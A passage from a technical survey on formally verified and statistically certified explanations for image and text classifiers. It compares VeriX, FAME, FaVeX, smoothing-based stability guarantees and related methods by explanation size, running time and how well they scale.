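Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) point out in *VERIX* that a failed proof can produce a useful counterexample, a perturbed input that gets a different prediction. For example, in the three-feature classifier at ε = 2, with feature 1 already free, trying to free feature 2 might produce (2, −2, 7), which scores −2 and gets the answer "no". VeriX returns one such counterexample for every feature in the explanation.

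The order of testing determines which minimal set the algorithm finds and can change the set's size. Suppose a score has to fall by 12 points to change the prediction, and an adversary could lower it by 10, 4, 4 and 3 points through four features. If the algorithm starts with the largest, it frees that feature and must fix the other three, since freeing any of them would bring the total to at least 13. If it starts with the smallest, it frees three features for a total of 11 points and fixes only the largest. In a linear classifier with two classes, starting with the least influential features always gives the smallest possible set. In a neural network, this is only a rule of thumb because features interact.

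VeriX orders pixels by their influence, which it estimates by replacing each pixel and measuring how much the network's confidence changes. On MNIST, this order gave sufficient sets of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. The difference was smaller on the GTSRB traffic signs, at 357 against 384. The replacement value serves as a baseline. Wu and colleagues used zero for the traffic signs but inverted the pixels on MNIST, where most of the background is already zero. The choice of baseline can't make an insufficient set pass the verifier, but it influences which of many sufficient sets the user sees. Boumazouza and colleagues object that the approach is circular, since choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, and that is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

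### Why each proof is hard

Most networks in this research consist of ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we knew which of these each neuron would do, the network would reduce to a linear function and the query would be easy. But 20 neurons can combine the two behaviors in about a million ways, and 100 neurons in about 10³⁰.

The query is NP-complete, meaning that a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. It is this hard because ReLU neurons can be combined to act as the logic gates AND, OR and NOT, so a network can encode any logical formula. A verifier that always found counterexamples quickly could therefore solve any logic puzzle quickly. Every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

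Most queries are easier than the worst case. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses a verifier that first bounds the network's output. Many neurons can't change state within the radius, and sometimes the bound alone settles the query. If it doesn't, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and splits the query into two cases, one for each state. Each case has tighter bounds and can be split again if necessary. Meanwhile, an attack searches for a counterexample. The number of cases can double with each round of splitting, so the verifier has a time limit and leaves the query unanswered if it reaches that limit.

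The deletion algorithm needs one query for each feature. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so an explanation could take 35 days at 60 seconds per query, or 174 days at VeriX's limit of 300 seconds. Many queries would finish early, but if every query timed out, the explanation would be the entire photograph and therefore useless, because a feature stays fixed unless the verifier proves that it can vary.

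A weak verifier makes explanations larger but not wrong. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving VeriX a verifier that computes bounds and never splits cases. The MNIST explanations grew from 181 pixels to 331, while the time per image fell from 175 seconds to 106. For the traffic signs, with a radius of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the explanations grew by only 8% and the time hardly changed, because bounds were often enough at such a small radius. Every network therefore has a provable explanation, even if it is only the trivial one that includes every pixel. As networks grow, the provable explanation tends to include more of the image, until it no longer explains anything.

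### Fewer queries and smaller networks

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of queries with a system called VeriX+, which tries to free a large batch of pixels, possibly hundreds, with a single query. If the proof fails, VeriX+ halves the batch and tries again. Batching cut the time on MNIST by 90% compared with VeriX. VeriX+ can also order the pixels by a bound on how far each one could lower the predicted class's score. This ordering needs no replacement value and made the GTSRB sets 38% smaller.

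Bassan and colleagues instead shrink the network by merging neurons that behave alike. The merged network outputs ranges that are guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs, so any set that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. A proof may fail on the merged network just because these ranges are too wide. The merged network starts with 10% of the original number of neurons, and when a proof fails, the method restores another 10% and tries again.

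This method took 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on GTSRB than running the deletion algorithm on the full network. The GTSRB explanations still took almost three hours each, down from six and a half. Bassan and colleagues prove that the method ends with a minimal set, but the proof assumes that the verifier settles every query. Their MNIST and GTSRB networks use sigmoid neurons, which respond along a smooth curve, and for these the verifier only bounds the output. Some pixels may therefore remain in a set only because the bounds were too loose.

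The sampling methods Anchors and SIS found sufficient sets for at most a quarter of the images in the same experiments, and they are not always faster than the verified method. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but SIS took 323 seconds on MNIST, compared with 122 for the verified method. Anchors also did badly on an earlier test by Wu and colleagues that was more forgiving than a worst-case test. They kept the pixels that Anchors selected and replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images from the same dataset. After 1,000 replacements per image, only 37 of 100 explanations for MNIST and 15 of 100 for GTSRB had preserved the prediction every time.

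The value of these proofs depends as much on the radius as on the running time. Bassan and colleagues used a radius of 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB, but 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because they found that network "not very robust". If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004. The CIFAR-10 proofs are valid, but they cover only changes of up to about a quarter of a step, so the region contains no other image that such a file could store. Even so, the sets contained 308 of the 1,024 pixels on average.

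### Freeing many pixels with one bound

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, gets more information out of each bound. In the three-feature classifier at ε = 2, the features we free can together give the adversary at most 12 points. Features 3, 1 and 2 give 0, 6 and 8 points respectively. We can free features 3 and 1 for a total of 6, but adding feature 2 would bring the total to 14, so the explanation is {2}. This takes one calculation instead of three queries. For a neural network, a bound provides similar values for every pixel, with a separate limit for each rival class. FAME first frees the pixels with the smallest values, then computes a new bound in which only a limited number of further pixels may change. The new bound is tighter, so FAME can often free more pixels in the next round.

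On a small convolutional network for GTSRB, with a radius of 0.01, FAME took 7.4 seconds per image and VeriX+ took 185. FAME's sets were also slightly smaller, averaging 322 pixels against 338, but they had not yet been proved minimal. When Boumazouza and colleagues added that proof, the time rose to 138 seconds, only 25% less than VeriX+, and the average size stayed at 322 pixels. Someone who needs a sufficient set and doesn't mind a few superfluous pixels can therefore skip the minimality proof and keep nearly all of the speed-up. On a fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's sets were larger than those from VeriX+, at 333 pixels against 313.

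Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a deeper network, a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 with roughly 6,000 neurons, on 100 images at a radius of 2/255 (two brightness steps). VeriX+ with its exact verifier ran out of time or memory. The first round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, which shows how loose the bounds become in a deeper network. Repeated rounds raised the average to 476 pixels in 32 minutes, leaving an explanation that covered 54% of the image. For the complete method, the paper reports an average of only 241 free pixels, which leaves an explanation covering 76%. The last stage should only increase the number of free pixels, so the two averages probably come from different selections of images.

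### Leaving the undecided pixels free

De Palma and colleagues used a larger network, a convolutional one with seven layers, 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17.2 million parameters. It came from certified training, which makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. They first tried to compute explanations in the usual sense, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. This took four hours per image on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10, and the verifier never found a counterexample. Every pixel in those explanations was included because its query had timed out. The explanations were sufficient, but they didn't show which pixels mattered and which were only hard to check.

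Their method, FaVeX, therefore sorts the pixels into three groups:

- **Invariants** are pixels that the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the prediction.
- **Counterfactuals** are pixels for which the verifier found a perturbed image with a different prediction.
- **Unknowns** are pixels for which it reached the time limit.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns, and fixing both groups is provably sufficient. FaVeX's important change is to leave the unknowns free for the rest of the search instead of fixing them. Later attacks can then perturb more pixels, so they succeed more often and end many queries early. On MNIST the time fell to 74 minutes, and 207 of the 457 pixels in the average explanation were counterfactuals. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 109 minutes, with 467 counterfactuals among 733 pixels. The explanations were about 1% larger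 than the earlier ones on MNIST and 0.4% larger on CIFAR-10.

In an MNIST example from De Palma and colleagues, the counterfactuals occupy a small part of the image and suggest how the digit could turn into another, whereas the ordinary explanation covers much of the image. The division is therefore useful, but a counterfactual here is weaker evidence than a pixel in a minimal set. Freeing any one pixel of a minimal set together with the proved invariants is enough to allow a flip, but a FaVeX flip may also rely on the unknowns. The verifier never proved that the invariants and unknowns are safe together, so a flip might even exist without the new pixel, and the attack might have missed it. The grouping also depends on the pixel order. With VeriX's order, the same CIFAR-10 images had 729 counterfactuals on average instead of 467.

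FaVeX saves time in several other ways. It frees pixels in batches until a single pixel fails on its own, then tests the rest one at a time. It can reuse the case splits from one query in the next. Its attacks start from the previous near miss and change only the newly freed pixel. On a GTSRB network with 20 neurons, these methods made FaVeX 20 times as fast as testing one pixel at a time with the same verifier. On the network with 230,000 neurons, where the computation took longest, FaVeX was 1.8 times as fast on MNIST and only 5% faster on CIFAR-10. Reusing case splits no longer helped at that size. Using batches alone was slower than testing pixels one at a time, because so many pixels had to stay fixed that most attempts to free a batch failed.

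### What counts as large

The table combines these results. Set sizes are averages, out of 784 pixels for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The times come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable between papers. For abstraction and refinement, the sizes come from runs limited to 100 seconds (MNIST), 1,000 seconds (CIFAR-10) and 10,000 seconds (GTSRB), but the times are for complete runs.

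| Method | Dataset and network | Radius | Images | Pixels in the set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | MNIST, small fully connected network | 0.05 | – | 181 | 2.9 min |
| VeriX+ | GTSRB, small convolutional network | 0.01 | up to 100 | 338 | 3.1 min |
| FAME | the same network | 0.01 | up to 100 | 322 | 7.4 s (2.3 min if proved minimal) |
| Abstraction and refinement | MNIST, 1,400 sigmoid neurons | 0.01 | 100 | 204 | 2 min |
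| Abstraction and refinement | CIFAR-10, about 4.2 million parameters | 0.001 | 100 | 308 | 20 min |
| Abstraction and refinement | GTSRB, about 0.6 million parameters | 0.01 | 100 | 231 | 2.8 hours |
| FAME | CIFAR-10, ResNet with about 6,000 neurons | 0.008 | 100 | 548 or 783 | 32 min |
| FaVeX | MNIST, 230,000 neurons | 0.25 | 3 | 457 (249 unknown) | 74 min |
| FaVeX | CIFAR-10, 230,000 neurons | 0.063 | 3 | 733 (266 unknown) | 109 min |

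The averages in the last two rows come from three images each, so they could easily change with a larger sample. These rows also combine the largest network with the largest radii, and the CIFAR-10 radius is eight times the one the network was trained for. This large radius accounts for some of the size of the sets, but at a much smaller radius many images might have needed no fixed pixels at all.

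Researchers in this field call even fairly small networks "large". Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME as the first method to scale to large neural networks while reducing the size of explanations, but the listed ReLU layer in the small GTSRB network has 20 neurons. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) describe their case studies as ranging from small to large, and the largest network has one hidden layer of 200 neurons. Unlike deletion, their method uses a single query to a logic solver to produce a formula describing a whole region of inputs with the same prediction. This took about ten seconds per MNIST digit, but the formulas had at least 209 terms, and attempts to simplify most of them exceeded the two-hour limit for the dataset.

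De Palma and colleagues are more cautious, and call their own networks small compared with those in many real applications. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020, has 86 million parameters, five times as many as the FaVeX network. The gap is larger in non-linear operations, whose number mainly determines how difficult a proof is. For one photograph, ViT-B/16 computes about 7.3 million activations in its ordinary layers and 5.6 million attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. That is 56 times the number in the FaVeX network, and none of these operations is a simple ReLU. Newer models are much larger. The biggest version of Meta's DINOv3, an image model from 2025, has about 7 billion parameters, 400 times as many as the FaVeX network.

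### Will explanations scale as verifiers do?

Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, but argue that verifiers are improving rapidly and their method will improve with them. The growth in the number of neurons covered supports this argument. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work on formal explanations, from 2019, covered networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons, trained to tell two MNIST digits apart. By 2026, FaVeX had covered networks with more than 10,000 times as many neurons. Much of this growth came from better verifiers. VeriX used Marabou, which runs only on ordinary processors, whereas FaVeX runs on a graphics card and uses the kind of fast bounds that have done best in recent verification competitions.

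However, the images are still no larger than 32 × 32 pixels, and the largest network had been trained to be easy to verify. Methods that guarantee minimal explanations have hardly scaled at all. De Palma and colleagues say VeriX and VeriX+ could compute minimal sets for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons, and their own larger explanations are not guaranteed to be minimal.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, gives some idea of what a single proof can cover. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks, up from 20 the year before. Several networks in the table, including the ResNet, come from this competition. Its benchmarks have also included a VGG-16 network for ImageNet since 2022 and small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 since 2023, so verifiers are not confined to ReLU networks or tiny pictures. But an explanation is much harder to produce than a single proof, because the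 deletion algorithm needs a long series of proofs, and they become harder as it frees more of the picture.

Reducing the number of proofs is the easier problem. If we treat each of the 196 patches in ViT-B/16's input as one feature, the worst case at 60 seconds per query falls from 35 days to a little over three hours. The explanation would be coarser but just as rigorous. It is harder to prove anything while most of a photograph can vary. Boumazouza and colleagues note that on ImageNet, even networks trained for robustness may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels. An explanation based on such a proof would include nearly the whole photograph.

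A better verifier can't make explanations small if the network itself is fragile, because no verifier can free a pixel when doing so would let an adversary change the prediction. FAME's 322-pixel explanations for traffic signs are proved minimal, so no verifier could remove a single pixel from them, though testing the pixels in another order might lead to a smaller set. These explanations cover almost a third of the image, and the proof holds only for changes of less than three brightness steps. In ImageNet photographs, an attack can often succeed through almost any small group of pixels, so the true minimal sets for an ordinary ImageNet network may be very large at any radius that covers visible changes.

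Researchers could check this without better verifiers by running the deletion algorithm on the 196 patches of a photograph, using several strong attacks in place of the verifier and freeing a patch whenever every attack fails. Each patch that stayed fixed would do so because an attack had found a real counterexample. The result would not be a formal explanation, since a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. But if most patches stayed fixed when tested in several different orders, the main obstacle would be the network's fragility, and training more robust networks would help more than building faster verifiers.

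## Do weaker guarantees reach large vision models?

Formal explanations have so far been limited to images of at most 32 × 32 pixels, but researchers have obtained other guarantees for full-size photographs and for vision transformers such as ViT-B/16. They did this by changing what the guarantee covers, which, depending on the method, may be a modified network, most random changes instead of all changes, the explanation's map, or only the network's last layers. Several of the methods also hide features by setting them to zero, so they rely on a baseline value, which robustness-based explanations were meant to avoid.

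### Hiding patches at random

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show how easily an explanation can fail. SHAP selects a quarter of the patches in a photograph of a goldfish, and a vision transformer given only those patches still classifies the image as "goldfish". Revealing one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl". Xue and colleagues call an explanation stable if revealing more patches never changes the prediction. A stability guarantee of radius r covers every set of up to r additional patches. Stability resembles sufficiency, but each patch outside the explanation either keeps its true content or is set to zero, and the radius counts patches instead of measuring changes in brightness.

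Multiplicative smoothing makes many copies of the image, keeping each patch in a share λ of the copies and setting it to zero in the rest. The network classifies every copy, and the average of its outputs is the prediction of a new, "smoothed" model.

Averaging limits how much any one patch can matter. Suppose λ is 1/8 and someone reveals one more patch. Seven eighths of the copies still hide that patch, so their outputs don't change. In the other eighth, the probability of a class can change by at most 1, so the average changes by at most 1/8. Revealing r patches changes the average by at most rλ. At worst, the leading class loses that much and the runner-up gains as much, so the prediction can't change if the lead is larger than 2rλ. With a lead of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, revealing any two patches can't change the prediction, but revealing three might. The argument doesn't depend on the network's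 structure, so it applies to a network of any size.

It also has a built-in limit. A lead can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ), which is one patch at λ = 1/2, two at 1/4 and four at 1/8. Xue and colleagues divide each photograph into 64 patches, so four patches are 6% of the image.

Xue and colleagues average over 64 masked copies of the image, whereas hiding patches independently would require 2⁶⁴ copies for an exact average. They assign each patch a random position on a dial with 64 marks, then turn the dial one mark at a time, showing only the patches that fall within a window covering a share λ of the dial. Over a full turn, each patch is visible in exactly a share λ of the copies, which is all the bound requires. The guarantee is therefore a worst-case proof, though each prediction takes 64 passes through the network.

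Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer and a ResNet50 on partly hidden images, then tested both on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most of all for the ResNet50, but the researchers described the loss as small. Two years later, in the doctoral dissertation *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Xue (2025) wrote that heavy smoothing leads to "conservative bounds and an impractical accuracy trade-off".

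The bounds seem conservative. When Xue and colleagues attacked smoothed models on 250 photographs, the explanations often withstood the addition of up to half the patches. But a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one, so the true radius could be anywhere between the few patches the proof covers and the 30 or so tested in the attacks.

At the small radii that multiplicative smoothing can certify without extreme masking, a simpler way to get a guarantee is to test every possible addition to the explanation. If an explanation contains 16 of the 64 patches, there are 213,052 ways to reveal between one and four of the other 48. At 1,000 images a second, a graphics card could test them all in under four minutes. This would give an exact worst-case answer for the original network, with no smoothing and no loss of accuracy. Xue and colleagues themselves tested every single-patch addition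 in one of their experiments. Smoothing is much faster, though, and testing every combination of up to eight patches would take more than five days.

### Counting how often the prediction survives

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces soft stability, which requires the prediction to stay the same for most ways of revealing up to r patches, rather than every way. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same for a randomly chosen way of revealing up to r patches. An explanation has the earlier property, which the paper calls hard stability, exactly when its rate is 100%.

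The stability certification algorithm estimates the rate by sampling. It draws random sets of up to r extra patches, runs the network with each set revealed, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples. For an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence (ε = δ = 0.1), this is ln(20) / 0.02 ≈ 149.8, so 150 samples are enough. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 265 samples, while halving the error to 0.05 at 90% confidence takes 600.

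The formula doesn't include network size, the number of patches or the radius, so anyone who can run a classifier 150 times can estimate its rate without changing the classifier or reducing its accuracy.

A second formula, ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε), requires only 22 samples for the same settings. If all 22 preserve the prediction, we can say with 90% confidence that at most 10% of the possible additions would change it. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but it is much weaker, because an explanation can receive this certificate even if thousands of additions would change the prediction.

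Jin and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a ResNet50 and a ResNet18 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches, and each explanation contained 49 of them. They estimated stability rates for additions of up to about 100 patches, far more than multiplicative smoothing can handle. Explanations from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on randomly masked copies of the image, had higher rates than gradient-based ones. All the methods did better than a random selection of patches. The rate can therefore distinguish between explanation methods on large networks, which the smoothing guarantees mostly failed to do.

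They also found that mild smoothing, with λ at 1/2 or above, often raises the stability rate while preserving most of the accuracy. The effect was largest for the two ResNets. They proved that smoothing multiplies an upper bound on the share of harmful additions by λ, so a bound of 20% becomes 10% at λ = 1/2. But the theorem assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays the same, and smoothing may shrink it too.

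An explanation can have a high stability rate even if its selected patches don't produce the original prediction. The rate compares the network's answer on the enlarged selection with its answer on the selection alone. If the network answers "turtle" for the full photograph but "coral reef" for the selected patches, the explanation can still have a stability rate of 100% for "coral reef". In their main experiments, Xue and colleagues had counted an explanation as stable only if its patches also gave the same answer as the full image. Anyone who reports a stability rate should make the same check, which takes only one more run of the network.

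### Certifying the map instead of the prediction

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies that an explanation's map will stay the same when the photograph changes slightly. It belongs to the separate literature on robust explanations, and its certificates don't cover the prediction, so a change to the photograph could change the prediction from "dog" to "cat" without violating any of them.

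The certification procedure adds random noise to a photograph 100 times, runs an attribution method on each noisy copy, and records which pixels rank in the top K%. It certifies a pixel as important if, with 99.9% confidence, the pixel would rank in the top K% in more than 75% of noisy copies. It certifies a pixel as unimportant if, with the same confidence, the pixel would rank outside the top K% in more than 75% of them. It abstains on the rest. The certified radius is the noise level multiplied by 0.674, the point on the standard bell curve with 75% of the area below it. A noise level of 0.15 gives a radius of 0.10.

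No change to the photograph smaller than 0.10 in Euclidean length, even an adversarial one, can alter the label of a correctly certified pixel. There is a small chance that sampling error caused a pixel to be certified wrongly. The label comes from a vote over noisy copies of the photograph, so the guarantee doesn't cover the map from a single run of the attribution method.

The radius is also small for a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows about 650 of the 150,528 values to change by one brightness step each. The largest radius that Anani and colleagues tested, 0.22, allows about 3,100 such changes.

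The tests of the procedure covered 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, including ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16, and used 100 photographs. The procedure doesn't modify the classifiers, so they kept their accuracy, but it abstains on pixels it can't certify. When applied to the input pixels, most gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels. RISE and LRP, which passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules, had the most.

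A very stable map can still be uninformative about the photograph. Anani and colleagues found that the plain gradient, applied to the last convolutional layer, had some of the highest certification rates because it produced nearly the same grid-like pattern every time. They also combined four photographs into one image and checked whether the certified pixels fell on the photograph that showed the class in question. For those gradient maps, localisation was close to chance. RISE combined stability with good localisation even on ViT-B/16, but it uses 6,000 random masks per map, so certifying one photograph with 100 noisy copies takes about 600,000 passes through all or part of the network.

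### From pixels to internal units

Two methods from 2026 look for sufficient sets among a network's internal units instead of the image's pixels. In a convolutional network, these units are the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, each of which records where one learned pattern appears in the photograph. In a vision transformer, they are patch tokens, the lists of numbers that the network keeps for each patch of the photograph and updates in every layer. There are far fewer of these units than pixels, and testing them requires rerunning only the last part of the network.

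*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches for a set of units that preserves the predicted class when all the other units are set to zero. It adapts delta debugging, which programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. The search zeroes half the units and discards them if the prediction stays the same. Otherwise it tries the other half, then smaller groups, until removing any single remaining unit would change the prediction.

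DD-CAM took between 1.5 and 2 seconds per image on average in a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight unmodified networks, including ViT-L/16, which has about 300 million parameters. In a separate test on 1,000 chest X-rays, its maps overlapped more with the areas radiologists had marked than the maps from any other method tested. Its overlap score was 0.263, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.181 for the next best method. But on average only 31% of the area DD-CAM highlighted was inside the radiologists' boxes.

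DD-CAM uses "sufficient" in a much weaker sense than formal explanations do. It means only that the prediction stays the same when all the other units are set to zero. Restoring some of those units could change the prediction, just as revealing one more patch changed the goldfish prediction to axolotl. Setting a unit to zero is also not quite the same as removing it, because in a transformer a zeroed token still receives a share of the attention and so influences the result.

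The claim of minimality also fails in some cases. For networks whose last layer is a weighted sum, such as ResNet-50, DD-CAM saves time by testing each unit only once. Khadka and colleagues say this version has the same guarantee, but a small example shows otherwise. Suppose units A, B and C contribute +2, +2 and −3 points to the predicted class's lead, for a total of 1. Zeroing either A or B would eliminate the lead, so the search keeps both. Zeroing C raises the lead to 4, so the search removes it. Either A or B could now be removed too, but the search has already tested them. A second pass would catch the mistake here, whereas the deletion algorithm for formal explanations needs only one pass.

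*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) returns to a worst-case guarantee. It fixes a set of units in the last layer before the output and lets every other unit take any value from 0 to 1. The set is sufficient if no combination of those values changes the prediction. Because the output layer is linear, each free unit reduces the predicted class's lead over a given rival most at either 0 or 1. A computer can therefore add up the worst-case effects for each rival class, much as we did for the three-feature classifier. With 512 units and three classes, finding a minimal sufficient set took between 5 and 331 milliseconds, depending on how carefully the search chose which unit to free next.

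This speed requires a linear output layer, which is common, and known limits on the values of the units before it, which few networks have. Hoarau and colleagues built a small convolutional network that keeps those units between 0 and 1, and trained it to recognise cats, dogs and birds. For other networks, they suggest estimating the limits from samples, which would replace the proof with a statistical guarantee. They leave transformers to future work.

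Even on this simple task, the average explanation contained between 354 and 434 of the 512 units. The proof covers any image that gives the selected units exactly the same values, but it no longer applies after a typical change to a photograph, which shifts nearly all the units slightly. Hoarau and colleagues display the selected units as a heat map, using integrated gradients or a similar method with a black image as the baseline. The proof covers the choice of units but not which pixels the heat map highlights.

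The table compares the five guarantees.

| Method | What stays the same | Under which changes | Worst case or average | Vision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative smoothing | The smoothed model's prediction | Revealing a few more patches (at most 4 of 64 at λ = 1/8) | Worst case, proved | Vision transformer, ResNet50 |
| Soft stability | The original model's prediction, at an estimated rate | Revealing up to r random patches (r up to about 100 of 147) | Average, within 0.1 at 90% confidence | Vision transformer, ResNet50, ResNet18 |
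| Pixel certificates | A pixel's label in the smoothed map | Any change to the photograph of length below 0.10 to 0.22 | Worst case, at 99.9% confidence | Five networks, including ViT-B/16 |
| DD-CAM | The predicted class | Setting all the other units to zero | One specific change | Eight networks, including ViT-L/16 |
| OPTIMUS-Prime | The predicted class | Any values from 0 to 1 for the other units | Worst case, proved | A small convolutional network with three classes |

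None of these methods produces a formal explanation, in terms of pixels, for an unmodified ImageNet network.

### What an average can miss

Soft stability extends furthest beyond what researchers can prove, but an explanation with a high stability rate can still have a serious weakness. Suppose an explanation contains 49 of 196 patches, and one of the other 147 changes the prediction whenever it is visible. The explanation isn't hard stable even at a radius of one patch. Yet only 2% of the 529,544 ways to reveal up to three more patches include the harmful one, so the stability rate is 98%. The test with 22 samples would miss the harmful patch 64% of the time and issue its certificate. With 150 samples, the chance of missing it would fall to about 5%, but the estimated rate would still be close to 98%. Revealing the 147 patches one at a time would take slightly fewer runs and be certain to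 find it.

The estimate of 98% is correct, but it applies to patches that appear at random. That may be enough for someone worried about haphazard gaps in an image, but it doesn't show whether someone who benefits from a different decision could cause it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and may not be enough in some high-stakes settings. Even for accidental changes, the rate depends on an artificial choice, since real changes to a photograph rarely consist of patches scattered uniformly across it.

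For small changes to pixels, the gap between the average and the worst case also tends to grow with image size, for the same reason that EVA's sampled ranges were too narrow on ImageNet. In a linear classifier whose weights all have the same magnitude, an adversarial change affects the output more than random changes of the same size do, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of input values. That square root is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for an ImageNet photograph. Real networks are more complicated, but a sampling test that estimates the worst case fairly well on a small benchmark may be far too optimistic about a large photograph.

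Replacing the worst case with an average also loses the counterexample that a failed proof can return. The patch that changed the decision may be the one a user most needs to see, but in an average it appears only as a few percentage points. For large vision models, it would be better to report the stability rate together with the smallest addition found in a thorough search that changes the prediction, and to test every addition of one or two patches. With 147 patches outside the explanation, testing those one- and two-patch additions takes 10,878 runs, or about 11 seconds at 1,000 images a second.

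## Do the methods carry over to text and language models?

Robustness-based explanations suit image classifiers because a pixel can change slightly and the prediction is a single class. Words can't be changed slightly in the same way, and a language model that writes a paragraph doesn't output a single class. Researchers have worked around the first problem for text classifiers, and have proved that explanations of networks with up to 18,000 parameters are sufficient. For language models with billions of parameters, they can delete parts of a prompt and check whether the output stays the same, but this doesn't show what would happen if those parts contained different words.

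### Words have no small changes

A network turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and an attack can change those numbers as it would change pixels. But most such lists don't correspond to any word. Suppose each word had just one number, with "good" at 2, "fine" at 1 and "dull" at −2, and the network stopped classifying a review as positive when the number for "good" fell below 0.8. An attack with a radius of 1.5 could lower that number to 0.5 and flip the prediction. But the only other word within that radius is "fine", and replacing "good" with "fine" would not flip the prediction. A radius of 4 would include "dull", which would flip the prediction but means something quite different.

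This problem affects proofs less than attacks. If a verifier proves that no vector within the radius changes the prediction, then no word within the radius does either. But a counterexample may be a vector that no text could produce, so the explanation may include a word even though no real replacement for it would change the prediction. A set of words proved sufficient is therefore still sufficient for real text, but it may not be minimal. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that gradient-based explanations also need significant workarounds for text, because words are discrete.

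Hsieh and colleagues let their attack change the word vectors. Their Yahoo! Answers classifier was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and it had 71% accuracy. Greedy-AS's lead on this dataset shows that it found words whose vectors are easy to exploit, but not that replacing those words with others would change the prediction.

### The smallest sufficient set of words

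La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, computed formal explanations for classifiers that label reviews and tweets as positive or negative. They looked for the smallest sufficient set of words, not just a minimal one. They let each word's vector vary either within the usual radius ε or within a box just large enough to contain the vectors of the k words closest to the original. The box always includes real replacements, but it also includes the empty space between them. They used boxes for most experiments, often with k at 15 or 25, because k was easier to interpret than ε and the verifier ran faster.

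The word vectors were trained on the same sentiment task, which tends to place words with a similar sentiment close together. This makes the replacements more sensible, but it can also cause the explanation to leave out a clearly negative word like "boring". If all the words near "boring" are just as negative, no permitted replacement makes the review look more positive. The published explanations mostly do contain words that express the sentiment, but those for the less accurate classifiers also include some that seem irrelevant, such as "film" and "and".

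One of their two algorithms uses the fact that a sufficient set must include at least one word from every attack set. It proposes the smallest set of words that includes at least one changed word from each counterexample found so far, and a verifier checks whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the verifier returns a new counterexample and the algorithm proposes another set. The first set to pass is the smallest possible, because any smaller set would include none of the changed words from at least one known counterexample. Attacks that change only a few words speed up the search because they leave fewer ways to build the set. The other algorithm searches for the largest group of words that can vary together without changing the model's prediction.

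The running time depended heavily on the text. For one tweet about a day of chores, the second algorithm took 0.44 seconds and the first took 25 minutes. For another tweet, the second took 16 minutes and the first took under three. Without the added attacks, the first algorithm reached the two-hour limit on both tweets. A larger radius also increased the second algorithm's reported time, from 8 ± 8 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 2,540 ± 2,539 seconds at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, some explanations already consisted of the entire review.

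These networks were very small, with 1,300 to 18,000 parameters, and represented each word with only five numbers. La Malfa and colleagues selected 40 texts from each of three datasets. The film-review snippets and tweets had 10 to 50 words, and the longer film reviews had 25 to 100. Even a 100-word review had only 500 input values, fewer than an MNIST image has.

The proofs exposed a weakness in Anchors, which tests sufficiency by sampling. For the fully connected networks, the words that Anchors selected preserved the prediction in 99.6% of random replacements on film-review snippets and 97.5% on tweets, but only 12.5% and 7.5% of those explanations were sufficient in the worst case. For the convolutional networks, the worst-case shares were 0% and 5.4%. Some of the failures may involve vectors that don't correspond to any word, so the shares might be higher if only real words counted.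 La Malfa and colleagues showed how to repair an insufficient explanation by adding the fewest words that make it provably sufficient.

The same method can test whether a decision depends on a word that shouldn't matter. For the fragment "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", the smallest sufficient set contained seven of the ten words, including the philosopher's name. When La Malfa and colleagues excluded the name, no sufficient set remained, so changing the name's vector alone could flip the prediction.

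### Hiding tokens in tweets

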